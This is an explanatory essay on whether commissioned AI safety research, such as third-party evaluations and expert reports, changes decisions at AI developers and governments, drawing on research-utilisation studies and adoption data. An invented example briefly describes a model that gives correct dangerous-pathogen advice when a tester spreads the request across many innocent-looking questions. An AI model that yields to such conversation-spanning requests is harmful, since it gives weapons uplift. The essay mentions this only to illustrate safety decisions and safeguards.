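# Why commissioned AI safety research does or does not change decisions at labs and regulators

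## How research can be used in a decision

Commissioned AI safety research is research on the risks of advanced AI, or on safeguards against them, that a company, government or funder orders, pays for or enables by giving researchers access. Advanced AI here means general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable of these models, commission research from their own staff and from third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a company's models or review its safety claims. Governments commission research from expert panels, consultants and public institutes, and charitable foundations fund more through grants.

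The research takes several forms. In a test, researchers try to get a model to behave harmfully and count how often they succeed. Developers usually summarise these tests in a system card, a document published with a new model that also describes its safeguards. An expert report gathers what specialists know about a risk for legislators and regulators. Reviewers judge whether the evidence supports a developer's own safety argument. Forecasters estimate when events will happen or how likely they are.

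People who commission AI safety research presumably want it to improve someone's decisions. The question of whether research does this is much older than AI. Research utilisation, the field that studies whether and how decision-makers use research findings, took shape in the United States in the 1970s. Tseng (2012) recounts in *The Uses of Research in Policy and Practice* how the sociologist Carol Weiss, one of the field's leading figures, came to it. In the 1960s, Weiss evaluated a programme in Harlem for the federal government's War on Poverty. She sent her three-volume report to Washington and never heard back. Disappointed, she wondered why the government had funded a study it was going to ignore, and this led her to the field.

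### Weiss's seven models

Weiss gave her best-known answer in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), which describes seven meanings of "using research." She hoped researchers who knew all seven would be less disappointed than those who looked for only one.

In the knowledge-driven model, basic research leads to applied research, then development, then application. The model assumes that the existence of knowledge creates pressure to use it. Weiss thought social science research was rarely used this way, because its findings seldom compel action and do not readily turn into technologies. Some AI safety research fits the model better, since engineers can build a new method of detecting misuse directly into a product.

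In the problem-solving model a decision is pending, some information is missing, and research supplies it. Most people who commission a study have something like this in mind. Weiss called the expectation "wildly optimistic", and AcaWiki's summary of *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* gives the conditions that she thought had to coincide:

- a well-defined decision, and people with the responsibility and jurisdiction to make it;
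- an issue that turns at least partly on information, and a clear idea of what information that is;
- research that supplies it in terms that match the circumstances of the choice;
- findings that are clear-cut, firmly supported and powerful;
- delivery while the decision-makers are still wrestling with the issue;
- findings that the decision-makers understand, and that do not run counter to strong political interests.

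A test of an AI model shortly before its release meets more of these conditions than an evaluation of an anti-poverty programme did. The decision is definite, someone in the company has to approve it, and it depends in part on what the model can do. Many developers have also published a safety framework, a policy on which risks call for which safeguards before they train a model further, use it or release it. The US National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) treats the census, whose results officials convert into seats in Congress almost by formula, as a rare exception. A safety framework brings the release decision closer to that case, but the law sets the rule for dividing up seats, whereas a developer writes its own framework, can revise it, and judges for itself whether a test result has crossed a threshold. Weiss's last condition is also hard to meet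 when the finding would delay a product.

In the interactive model, researchers are one group among many, alongside officials, journalists, planners and interest groups, who pool what they know and believe to make sense of a problem. The process does not run in a straight line from research to decision, and politicians sometimes have to decide before the research is complete.

In the political model, participants have already taken positions that new evidence is unlikely to change, and they use research to argue their side. Weiss still thought this use had value, because a finding that already has supporters is more likely to affect the outcome than one without them. For this use to be fair, though, all sides must have access to the research.

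In the tactical model, the content of the findings hardly matters. An agency under attack can answer that it has a study in progress. It can also borrow prestige from well-known researchers, or support so many academics that they rally to its defense when its budget comes up. Hanney, Gonzalez-Block and colleagues (2003) write in *The utilisation of health research in policy-making* that announcing a study under pressure may be a cynical way to delay, but it can also give politicians a breathing space in which they are less likely to do something irrational.

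Weiss believed that most social research influences policy through enlightenment, in which concepts and general ideas, more than particular findings, gradually enter the thinking of officials and the informed public. Over the years, these ideas change what people regard as a problem and which remedies they consider. She was wary of this process because wrong and oversimplified ideas spread the same way, and the National Research Council quotes her remark that the result can look like "endarkenment".

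In her last model, research is one part of the intellectual life of a society. The fashions of a period shape what legislators worry about, what funders pay for and what researchers choose to study. This makes influence hard to trace, since when a law on AI risk follows a report on AI risk, the same wave of public concern may have produced both.

### Instrumental, conceptual, symbolic and imposed use

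The seven models mix up how research reaches people with how they use it. Later writers often use a shorter division, which Hanney and colleagues also set out. In instrumental use, a finding directly changes a specific decision. In conceptual use, it changes how decision-makers understand a problem but doesn't settle a particular decision. In symbolic use, people cite research to justify, defend or postpone a decision they reached on other grounds, including a decision to carry on as before. Weiss's problem-solving model is instrumental use, her enlightenment model is conceptual use, and her political and tactical models are mostly symbolic. The interactive model describes a route that can lead to any of the three. "Uptake" covers all these uses, so a report of uptake needs to specify which kind occurred.

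The National Research Council separates tactical use, such as citing evidence to support a bill, from symbolic or ritualistic use, in which an organisation collects information with no real intention of taking it seriously. But the William T. Grant Foundation, a US funder of research on young people, puts tactical, political and symbolic use in one category. The single category is more practical for AI cases, because outsiders can rarely tell how seriously a company or ministry meant to take a report when commissioning it.

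Symbolic use has a bad reputation among researchers, which is only partly deserved. The National Research Council points out that once policy-makers argue from evidence, their opponents find it harder to ignore that evidence or leave it unchallenged. For example, if a government quotes a safety report to defend a weak law, the law's critics can quote the same report in response.

Any of these kinds of use can also be imposed, meaning that a law, contract or funding rule obliges an organisation to obtain research or to act on it. According to Tseng, the No Child Left Behind Act, the US schools law of 2002, contained more than 100 references to "scientifically based research" and required school districts to use research when they chose curricula and teaching programmes. De Goede (2010) reports that Dutch law has required municipalities since 2003 to draw up a health policy every four years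 and to base it on epidemiological research, but that the attempt to bring researchers and policy-makers together did not always succeed.

An obligation to obtain research is different from an obligation to act on it. A developer that must commission an outside test before release can comply fully, file the report and release the model on the planned day. The law has then ensured that a test took place, but nobody may have used the result instrumentally. A developer's voluntary safety framework does not count as imposed use while the developer is free to rewrite it, but it would if a law or contract held the developer to it.

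### One finding, three uses

An invented case shows how much the three kinds differ. Suppose a frontier developer plans to release a model on 1 June. In April it pays a third-party evaluator to find out whether the model, with its safeguards switched on, would help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. The model refuses in most of the evaluator's 60 attempts, but in 9 it gives correct advice on a step where amateurs tend to fail. In all 9, the tester spread the request over many innocent-looking questions in a long conversation. On 10 May the evaluator sends its report to the company's head of safety, who takes it to the chief executive. The chief executive has the authority to release the model and so is the decision owner. The head of safety is an intermediary, someone who carries findings from researchers to a decision owner.

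Suppose the use is instrumental, so the finding changes both the release date and the safeguards. Under its safety framework, the company must have stronger safeguards for a model that gives this sort of help, and the chief executive delays the release. Engineers add a filter that reads whole conversations instead of single messages. The evaluator repeats the test without getting any dangerous advice, and the company releases the model on 20 June.

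If the use is conceptual, the chief executive reads the same report, judges that its advice adds little to what a textbook offers, and releases the model unchanged on 1 June. But the report leads the company's safety team, which had been testing models one message at a time, to think of misuse as something that can build up over a conversation. A year later the team designs the tests for the next model with this in mind, though by then nobody mentions the report.

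As an example of symbolic use, suppose that in March the chief executive had promised investors the June date, and no result would have changed it. The lab then writes in the system card that independent experts tested the model for biological risks and that it refused most of their requests. A minister who does not want to regulate such models could cite the same report as a reason for another year of study.

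A cautious decision can also involve symbolic use. The company might have decided in April, before the test, to wait until 20 June because it was short of computing capacity, then announced in May that it was holding the model back because of the evaluator's findings. The public record would show a worrying test followed by a delay, just as in the instrumental version.

The William T. Grant Foundation stresses that these kinds of use are not mutually exclusive, so a single report can serve several purposes at once. It also adds another kind, process use, which covers what people learn by taking part in the research. For example, engineers who help an evaluator run its tests may learn more from that work than the chief executive learns from the report.

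### From receiving a report to acting on it

The kinds of use describe what a finding does in a decision. A different tradition asks how far it gets. Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, adapted a scale by Knott and Wildavsky into six rungs:

1. Transmission: researchers send their results to the practitioners concerned.
2. Cognition: the practitioners read and understand them.
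3. Reference: the practitioners cite the work in their own reports and plans.
4. Effort: they try to adopt the results.
5. Influence: the results affect their choices and decisions.
6. Application: the results give rise to applications and extensions.

The ladder helps to identify where research failed to influence a decision. A report that never left the evaluator's office has a different problem from one that the safety team understood but the chief executive overruled. Landry and his colleagues asked social scientists at Canadian universities how far up the ladder their work got. A third said it reached the top at least sometimes, though they were reporting on their own success.

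The scale is weaker where it assumes that each rung builds on the one below. In the symbolic version of the invented case, the report reaches the third rung, a mention in the system card, but no effort or influence follows. In the conceptual version, it affects the design of next year's tests without anyone citing it. People can even act on research they have never heard of. The William T. Grant Foundation gives the example of a school district that adopts a curriculum without knowing that studies support it. A citation is therefore only a rough guide to how far up the scale the research got.

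### Why use is hard to prove

Citations are the easiest thing to count, and people who want to show that research had an effect often start there. In *Does citation matter?*, Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018) examined how well citations indicate influence. They collected 86 documents on childhood obesity policy that government agencies in New South Wales, Australia, produced between 2000 and 2015, extracted the references and read the passages around them. Just under half of the documents cited research on obesity. Some showed clear influence, such as the plan for one children's programme, which stated that its designers had adapted it from an existing evidence-based programme. The same programme's documents also cited a 1988 study on the involvement of parents, but the researchers could tell only that the study supported the argument, not whether it had shaped the policy. They concluded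 that a citation shows that a publication was accessible to the writers and relevant to their topic.

The count also understates the use of research, because some documents repeated findings without naming a source or referred only vaguely to "significant research". More than a quarter of the 86 documents were not publicly available, and the researchers had to request them from the health ministry. Reports that the agencies had commissioned seemed especially influential, and one government submission acknowledged copying passages from such reports word for word. That is encouraging for commissioned research, but a submission can reproduce a report at length without any change to the policy.

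Even a real change after a report might have happened anyway. Hanney and colleagues ask whether the policy would have changed without the research, but nobody can rerun the decision to find out. *Looking both ways* (Newson, King and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 144 studies that had tried to connect health research with policy and found two equally large groups. Studies in the first group mostly start from a piece of research and trace its effects forward. This keeps the particular research in view, but research is usually only one of many factors in a decision, and there is no control case for comparison. Studies in the second group mostly start from a decision and trace backwards to what influenced it. This gives a fuller picture of the pressures on the decision-makers but often obscures what any single piece of research contributed. The review recommends combining the two approaches. For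 an AI case, that means tracing the report's effects outwards from the evaluator's office and also examining what else was influencing the company or legislature in the same weeks.

Some evaluators aim only for a reasonable claim that the research contributed to the outcome. *Developing a framework to evaluate knowledge into action interventions* describes an approach from the evaluation theorist John Mayne, which is to set out the steps by which the work should have had its effect, collect evidence for each step, and then weigh other explanations for the outcome. Michael Quinn Patton, another evaluation theorist, objects that so many things interact in a complex system that it becomes meaningless to ask what would have happened otherwise. His objection is strong for a law that took years and involved hundreds of people, but much weaker for a release decision that a few executives made in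 a few weeks, because earlier drafts, dated messages and the company's prior plans can show what it was already likely to do.

In company cases, the difficulty is more often unreliable testimony. Impact studies have relied heavily on interviews with the researchers, who have reason to exaggerate. *A narrative review of research impact assessment models and methods* urges evaluators to interview the users of research as well and to check both accounts against independent documents. With AI developers, both accounts can be biased, because the evaluator wants to have influenced the decision and the company wants to have listened.

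Conceptual use is the hardest to establish, because people's ideas can change without leaving a written record. Newson and Rychetnik's team found that they could not detect it from policy documents. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Conceptual Use of Research Evidence May Be More Common Than You Think* describes an attempt to detect it in the US Congress. Researchers coded 786 bills, hearings and floor debates on childhood obesity and interviewed 12 congressional staffers. They classed 68% of 6,684 uses of research as conceptual, 13% as instrumental and 12% as tactical. Among other clues, they took an argument that moved from evidence to conclusion as a sign of conceptual use, and the reverse order as a sign of tactical use. This rule is clever but can fail, since a speaker who made up their mind long ago can still begin with the evidence. The researchers also counted attempts to change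 other people's understanding as conceptual, and 73% of their conceptual cases involved persuading other policy-makers. Under a stricter definition, many of those would count as tactical.

Because conceptual use leaves little trace, documents will understate it, and a report that changed no decision may still have mattered. But "it changed how people think" is also the natural defence of any report that changed nothing, and it is nearly impossible to refute. The claim is credible when later evidence supports it, such as a new kind of test, a borrowed definition or a decision-maker's own account of a change of mind. The National Research Council doubts that even users themselves can sharply distinguish between the ways they use knowledge.

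### Questions to ask of a case

Six questions bring this down to things that documents and witnesses can at least partly answer.

- **Who commissioned the work?** The commissioner usually chooses the question, and may also control the researchers' access and what they can publish.
- **Who owned the decision?** A finding can persuade everyone except the person with the authority to act on it. In a legislature or a large company that authority may be spread over several people.
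- **When did the findings come?** Research that arrives after a decision cannot have changed it, though it can still defend it or affect the next one.
- **Who carried them?** Some reports go straight to the decision owner. Others depend on a member of staff, an adviser, an advocacy group or a journalist, who will select and simplify.
- **What changed?** The answer should be something specific, such as a release date, a safeguard, a clause in a bill or a grant, with evidence of how it stood before.
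- **What would probably have happened without the findings?** Earlier drafts, existing commitments, commercial pressures and other studies with the same message all bear on this, and the answer will usually be a matter of likelihood.

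## What predicts uptake in government and other organisations

Most researchers who study the causes of uptake ask officials and other researchers what helped or hindered the use of research. Only a few go back to an organisation after a study to check whether anyone acted on the results, because hardly anyone records what happens next. These follow-ups are more reliable, since an official can sincerely value evidence and still not act on it.

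*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) is one of the most complete follow-ups. It traces 73 randomised controlled trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a "nudge unit" that applies behavioural science to public services.

### What 30 cities did with 73 trials

In each trial, a city department and the unit's scientists wrote a letter, postcard, email or text message asking residents to do something, such as pay an overdue bill, register a business online or turn up for a police entrance exam. The message contained a nudge, which is a cheap change in wording or presentation that doesn't force anyone to act, such as plainer instructions or a mention that most people pay on time. The team sent the message to a random group of residents and compared them with a control group. The nudges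 raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%.

Conditions for adoption were unusually good for commissioned research. The staff who would adopt a nudge helped design it, and the city's lawyers and communications staff could raise objections before the trial began. The unit tried to test only messages the city could plausibly keep using. Afterwards it sent a report of a few pages and presented the results to city leaders. Years later, some staff mentioned the results to the researchers without being reminded of them, and 14 out of 15 remembered them correctly.

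The researchers began contacting the departments in March 2021. After a year and an average of four exchanges with each department, they had an answer for all 73 trials, so their sample includes failures as well as successes. They counted a nudge as adopted if the department had used at least one of the tested versions after the trial, even if it had since stopped. By this measure, the cities adopted a nudge after 20 of the trials (27%).

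Before publishing, the researchers asked 118 people, mostly academics and nudge-unit staff, to predict the results. On average they guessed 32%, which was close, but they were wrong about the reasons. They expected the cities to adopt what worked. A short brief under the same title by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) gives the counts behind several of these comparisons:

| Feature of the trial | Cities adopted a nudge in |
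|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 4 of 16 trials (25%) |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 10 of 33 (30%) |
| City below / above median population | 22% / 32% |
| City staff from the trial had all left / at least one remained | 19% / 33% |
| The trial introduced a new communication | 6 of 52 (12%) |
| The trial changed an existing communication | 14 of 21 (67%) |

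Cities were about as likely to adopt a nudge whether or not its trial had found a statistically significant result, meaning one larger than chance alone would usually produce. The forecasters had expected cities to adopt 47% of the nudges with significant positive results. Adoption differed somewhat more by effect size, rising from 17% among the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% among the third with the largest, but there were so few trials that this difference could be due to chance. The gap between departments that had kept their staff and those that had lost them could also be due to chance.

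Adoption depended most on whether the city had already been sending the communication before the trial. Cities adopted two thirds of the nudges that were added to letters they already sent every year. Adoption was rare when the unit and the city had created a new letter for the trial, even for two nudges with effects of more than 20 percentage points. The gap in adoption between existing and new communications was 55 percentage points, while the forecasters had expected 11.

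The researchers also fitted a model in which officials start with a belief about a nudge and revise it after the trial. The weight that a rational official should give the trial's estimate is

w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σₛ²),

where σ₀² is the variance of the official's prior belief and σₛ² is the sampling variance of the estimate. A confident official has a small σ₀² and moves little. The fitted value of σ₀ was 0.23 percentage points, and the median trial had a sampling variance of 0.35, which gives 0.053 / (0.053 + 0.35), or about 0.13. The cities behaved as if a typical trial deserved 13% of the weight and their prior opinion the other 87%.

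The average combines two very different groups of trials. When the communication already existed, cities adopted 90% of the nudges with significant results and 45% of the others, which works out at 9 of 10 and 5 of 11. By subtraction, when the communication was new, they adopted only 1 of the 23 nudges with significant results and 5 of the 29 others. These numbers are small, and the pattern is weaker when measured by effect size instead of significance. Still, they suggest that evidence affected how cities worded letters they were going to send anyway, but had little influence on whether they sent a letter at all.

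### Organisational inertia and its rivals

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia, the tendency of an organisation to carry on with what it already does. They split adoption into two steps, in which a city decides whether to send a communication and then what to put in it. If the city already mails a yearly reminder about business taxes, it has the address list, the budget and someone whose job is to send the letter. The letter needs wording anyway, so using better wording adds almost nothing to the cost. If the reminder existed only for the trial, those arrangements lapse when the trial ends, and someone has to work to restore them.

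If this explanation is right, cities that did not adopt a new communication should have sent nothing at all, rather than a plainer version, and that is what happened in every case. Cities that did send something should have chosen the better version. In trials that compared several nudges and led to adoption, the city chose the most effective one in five of six cases.

But cities did not randomly choose which trials used an existing letter, so something else could have caused the gap. The researchers considered three other explanations. The first was the cost of printing and postage, which a city has already budgeted for if it sends the letter every year. However, the gap was nearly identical for emails and text messages, which cost almost nothing to send.

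Another possible explanation for the gap is that departments with existing communications were better run. The gap remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city, although only ten cities had trials of both kinds. They also looked at how many forms each department put online and how often it updated them. On these measures, departments in the study were much like their counterparts in similar cities. But the measures are a fairly crude guide to competence, and departments with existing communications did tend to post more forms, so the check does not entirely rule out this explanation.

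The last alternative explanation was some unmeasured difference, such as officials having more faith in nudges added to familiar letters. The researchers thought it more likely that officials had more faith in the new mailings, because a city would be unlikely to set one up for a trial unless it expected it to work. The gap was still 60 points, with a standard error of 15, after adjusting for policy area, medium, staff seniority and other features. Inertia is the best explanation of the four, though the evidence for it is still observational.

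"Inertia" can cover several problems, from a shortage of staff to a lack of interest at the top. To separate them, the researchers surveyed city employees about 25 trials in which a nudge had worked and the city had not adopted it, along with 45 officials from other cities. They asked how much each of seven things would help a city adopt a successful nudge:

- priority from key decision-makers
- timely reminders
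- logistical and technical support
- more staff hours
- training by outside consultants
- money for the communication
- stronger evidence

Both groups rated priority from decision-makers highest, and stronger evidence and reminders lowest. One official explained that evaluation came on top of people's regular jobs, and that a task their manager did not expect of them "falls off their priority list". The low rating for stronger evidence also makes sense, because the employees were answering about nudges that had already worked, and another trial would have told them little.

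The researchers then estimated that if every city had adopted its most effective nudge whenever the effect was positive, the share of message recipients who did what the city wanted, such as paying a bill or registering a business, would have risen by 2.70 percentage points on average. Actual adoption raised it by 0.89 points, a third of that.

New communications account for about 85% of the loss, or 1.54 of the 1.81 points when weighted by the number of trials. In the 52 trials of new communications, the cities gained 0.32 points of a possible 2.48, compared with 2.31 of a possible 3.24 in the 21 trials of existing communications. These figures assume that effects last after the trial. They also use the best-performing version from each trial, which probably overstates the nudges' effects a little, since the top version often does best partly by chance.

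### Telling mayors about research

Every department in the city trials knew its own results, so the trials cannot show whether it helps to tell officials about research they don't know about. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in Brazil that tested this. The researchers worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan association that trains mayors and represents them in the capital.

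The first experiment tested whether officials wanted research and believed it. The researchers asked 764 officials, most of them mayors, to guess how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. Each official could then buy the results of a real study with tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States. They gave up tickets worth about $36 on average. After seeing a result, they moved their estimates roughly a third of the way towards it.

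About a quarter of the officials did not change their estimates at all. The officials gave large studies more weight than small ones, but not as much more as the difference in size justified. The Colombian study, for example, had nearly 11 times as many participants as the Jamaican one. A rational learner's ratio of weight on the study to weight on prior belief would therefore be nearly 11 times as high for the Colombian study, but the officials' ratio was only 1.8 times as high. On average, they were no more reluctant to accept results that contradicted their views than results that supported them.

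The second experiment measured policy on reminder letters to taxpayers, which earlier trials had found to be cheap and effective. In late 2016 the confederation held a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors, and the researchers randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors in their sample to a session on the letters. A local instructor spent half an hour explaining what the letters were, what the trials had found and which features made the letters work, then took questions for 15 minutes. The mayors who attended saw a template for the letter and left with a printed summary.

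Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and reached at least one official in 81% of them. In the control group, 32% of respondents said their municipality used some form of reminder. Attending the session raised this share by 10 percentage points.

That 10-point effect applies only to the mayors who attended. Just 37.9% of those invited did, so the researchers compared everyone invited with everyone not invited, then scaled up the difference to account for the mayors who stayed away. The effect of an invitation alone was therefore about 4 points. The 10-point estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3, so the data are compatible with anything from roughly no effect to about 20 points. Reassuringly, answers from tax officials, who had less reason than mayors to exaggerate, produced almost the same estimate.

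It is harder to say how much of the effect came from the research. Some mayors may not have known that such letters existed, and the session may have reminded others that collecting taxes was important. Hjort and colleagues point out that a third of the control group already used reminders, so the idea was not unknown. They also note that the session did not increase the use of financial incentives for paying tax, as it might have if it had only drawn attention to tax collection. They accept that a simple recommendation from the same people, without the research, might have worked as well.

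DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data to see whether existing routines mattered there too. They estimated that the session persuaded about 42% of the municipalities that already sent a letter to use all three recommended features, compared with about 3% of those that would have had to start sending one. The first estimate has a standard error of 21 percentage points, and a different model, in which municipalities adopt the letter and its features together, fits the data about as well. The reanalysis therefore adds only a little support to the result from US cities.

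### Adoption rates elsewhere

An adoption rate of 27% is not unusual. DellaVigna and colleagues compare it with rates from the few other studies that measured adoption. Among firms, Cho and Rust (2010) studied car rental, Atkin and colleagues (2017) studied football makers, and Bloom and colleagues (2020) studied textile plants. Kremer and colleagues (2019) followed projects that the US Agency for International Development had funded, and Wang and Yang (2022) followed policies that the Chinese government first tried in some regions.

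| Who decided | What they could adopt | What counted as adoption | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sites of a US car-rental firm | Prices that vary with the age of the car | Using such prices | 0% |
| 132 football makers in Pakistan | A more efficient production method | Making over 1,000 balls with it | 14% |
| 41 organisations with US aid grants | Innovations such as home solar systems | Reaching over a million people | 24% |
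| 30 US cities | Nudges from 73 trials | Using a nudge after the trial | 27% |
| 1,465 Brazilian municipalities | Tax reminder letters | Using them over a year later | 36% |
| 28 textile plants in India | 38 standard management practices | Share in use nine years later | 46% |
| Chinese central ministries | 633 policies tried out regionally | National roll-out | 54% |

The rates are not directly comparable, because it is much easier to use a letter once than to reach a million people. The Brazilian figure also includes many municipalities that would have sent reminders without any research. The table does show that organisations often fail to use good evidence, even when they have a financial reason to use it. Most of the football makers, for example, did not adopt the new method, although it could have saved them money.

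Kremer and colleagues also found something close to the routine effect. Projects that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely to spread widely as those that had to build one, though using an existing network may also have been cheaper.

### What officials say and what organisations do

Surveys of officials suggest more research use than the follow-ups do. Amara, Ouimet and Landry (2004), in *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research in Government Agencies*, surveyed 833 government officials and found that all three kinds of use played a significant part in their agencies' work. Use varied widely between policy areas, and different factors predicted each kind.

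The city trials offer some support for that last finding. DellaVigna and colleagues also recorded "broad adoption", in which a city used similar wording for another purpose or later ran its own trials. This is closer to conceptual use than sending the tested letter is. Broad adoption happened in 22% of cases and was more common after significant results, but no more common where the communication had already existed. These figures are less reliable than the main results because they depend on what staff happened to mention. If they are right, a good finding can change an organisation's other work even when nobody acts on it directly.

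*A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) is the main source on why people say they use or ignore research. It covers 145 studies from more than 59 countries, mostly on health policy, and counts how many mentioned each factor. The most common barriers were poor access to research (63 studies), findings that were unclear, irrelevant or unreliable (54), bad timing or lack of opportunity (42), policy-makers' lack of research skills (26) and cost (25). The most common facilitators were good access (65), collaboration (49), clear and relevant findings (46), and good relationships with policy-makers (39) and with researchers or information staff (37).

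These counts measure how often a factor comes up, not how much it affects uptake. Of the 145 studies, 109 reported people's perceptions, while only 14 used documentary proof of research use and 11 used observation. Academics wrote nearly all of the studies, and three listed policy-makers as authors. A researcher whose report was not used may more readily blame poor dissemination than a lack of interest among people with authority.

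The city trials had removed most of the barriers on this list. The research was local, relevant and short, and city staff had helped to produce it and could remember its findings. The cities still ignored nearly three quarters of it. Only 3 of the 145 studies in the review named a lack of managerial will as a barrier, yet city staff rated priority from decision-makers above every other factor.

The two findings can be reconciled if access and collaboration are often necessary but not sufficient. All 73 trials had both, so they cannot show how much worse adoption would have been without them. The Brazilian experiment did vary access, and access helped. Once officials have the research and understand it, though, adoption depends on whether anyone has the time, authority and means to act. People who have not reached that stage will name access as the problem, and they may be right about their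 own case.

Even so, what people say would help does not reliably predict what does. Agte, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives, Evidence, and Reminders for Bureaucrats*, ran a nationwide experiment in the Dominican Republic, where the education ministry had ordered schools to run a programme that had worked in an earlier trial. Only 37% of schools in the control group verifiably did so. Sending principals the research evidence had no effect, and neither did modest financial incentives or an offer of help. Additional reminder calls raised the figure by 20 percentage points, although US city staff had rated reminders as one of the two least useful options.

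The school principals had an order from the ministry, and a reminder can help someone who has forgotten an order. The city staff had none, and a reminder may do little for someone whose manager never asked for the work. The Dominican result also complicates the account of inertia. Schools that had run the programme in the original trial were no more likely than other schools to run it later, so the work of setting it up was probably not what held the others back. Agte and colleagues think the principals had too much else to attend to. An organisation can therefore fail to act on research because acting requires new arrangements or because nobody is thinking about it.

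### Four conditions to look for in AI cases

These studies suggest that commissioned AI safety research should be more likely to change a decision when it arrives at the right time, there is a capable intermediary, the person responsible for the decision wants the answer, and the research fits an existing routine. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

Timing has the weakest support from measured adoption. The review by Oliver and colleagues found that poor timing was a leading barrier, but mainly from people's own accounts. The Brazilian mayors heard about reminder letters just before their terms began, which was probably a good moment, but no comparison group heard about them later. The rest of the case for timing is the obvious point that a finding can come too late. In an AI case, the important date is when the company or government became committed, which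 may be well before the announcement. Lateness matters less for decisions that recur regularly, such as releases and budgets.

There is somewhat more evidence on intermediaries. Landry and colleagues found that Canadian social scientists met the main barriers before they had sent their results to anyone. An intermediary who reliably delivers findings could remove that obstacle. The Brazilian confederation gave the researchers access to thousands of mayors who trusted it, but nobody tested the same session under another organiser. In the US cities, adoption was higher where someone who had worked on the trial was still there to champion it, but the difference nearly disappeared once the researchers allowed for other features of the trials. A useful check for an AI finding is whether the person who championed it was still in the job when the time came to act.

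The staff survey and the Brazilian evidence support decision ownership as a predictor of uptake. In Brazil, the people in the room could order the letters themselves. Seniority alone seems to matter less. In the city trials, having a department director or chief on the project made no clear difference. The Dominican schools show that a decision by the right authority can still fail if the people who must carry it out are busy with other things. In an AI company, the chief executive might accept a recommendation that an engineering team never finds time to implement. So an AI case needs evidence both that the decision owner wanted an answer and that someone had the job of carrying out the decision.

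Fit with an existing routine has the best evidence, from the US cities and to a lesser extent from Brazil and the aid projects. It predicts that AI developers will more readily adjust something they already do, such as a filter or a pre-release test, than set up something new. Governments should likewise find it easier to add a requirement to an existing reporting system than to create an agency. Uptake should therefore depend on what a report recommends as well as what it finds. If two reports identify the same risk, the one that recommends a change to next month's test should be more likely to be acted on than the one that recommends a new department.

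At the far end of this range, adoption needs no new decision. Some companies run online experiments on platforms that automatically switch to whichever version performs best, and DellaVigna and colleagues note that only such a system would remove inertia completely. A safety framework could come close to this if a test result triggered a safeguard without anyone's approval.

### Why city letters may be a poor guide to AI companies

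The largest difference is in what an organisation loses by adopting a finding. A better letter is nearly free and usually brings the city money or saves it trouble, whereas a company that delays a new AI model can lose revenue, investors' confidence and its lead over rivals. The trials also began only after the cities had dealt with legal and political objections, so they provide almost no evidence about what happens when a decision-maker understands a finding but doesn't like it.

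Competition makes this worse, because a developer that adds a costly safeguard may lose customers to one that doesn't, while much of the benefit goes to the public. A city doesn't risk losing residents to its neighbour when it makes a parking fine clearer. The firms in the comparison table are also a poor guide to how developers will act, because the changes they were offered were meant to help their own business. If many firms pass up changes that would benefit them, there is little reason to expect them to adopt expensive ones that mainly benefit other people, unless a law, their customers or their own convictions push them to.

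Inertia may also favour action. In the cities, the default was that no letter went out, but at a company with a release date, a finished model and a marketing plan, the default is to release the model on time. Research that supports the release will then seem to have been adopted, while research that challenges it has to overcome both inertia and the cost of delay.

In some respects, though, AI companies should find it easier to act on research. A major release is one of the most important decisions a developer makes, so a serious finding is less likely to go unnoticed than a result about utility bills. The company also has skilled engineers who can change the product within days. Inertia may matter less for the release than for the smaller recommendations that remain once the company has turned to the next model.

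The people who forecast the results of the city trials expected firms to adopt more of what they test than cities do. DellaVigna and colleagues knew of no comprehensive data on whether firms do, but they suspect that firms face similar bottlenecks, because somebody still has to decide to act after an experiment. They also doubt that companies, which have profits to protect, will give researchers records as complete as the nudge unit's. Outsiders studying AI companies have the same problem, because most of what they know about a company's use of research comes from what the company chose to publish or someone leaked.

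## How often AI evaluation findings lead to documented action

Outsiders cannot easily do for AI evaluations what DellaVigna and colleagues did for city letters, which was to ask every department what it had done after the trial. They can, however, count what companies have said in public. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler did this in November 2026 for a policy research centre at Harvard, in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*

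The team gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. It classed 211 of these (19%) as adverse, meaning that they were empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these adverse findings, 179 met the team's preset criteria for significant risk.

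For 154 of those 179 findings (86.0%), the team found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. The team also found policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

| Findings | Number | What the team looked for | How many had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse | 211 | Policy uptake | 40 (19%), one of them binding |
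| Adverse and significant-risk | 179 | Documented company response | 25 (14%) |

Governments did not necessarily respond more often than companies, because the two percentages have different denominators. The 211 findings include 32 that did not meet the significant-risk criteria, and any number of those 32 could be among the 40 that policy-makers took up. Policy-makers could therefore have taken up anywhere from 8 (4%) to 40 (22%) of the 179 more serious findings, a range that includes the companies' 14%.

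The 39 cases without binding action could involve any of the kinds of use. Conceptual use would matter here because some evaluators write mainly for governments. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the institute's mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. If a test helps a minister understand a risk better, it has served part of its purpose, even if no company changes anything.

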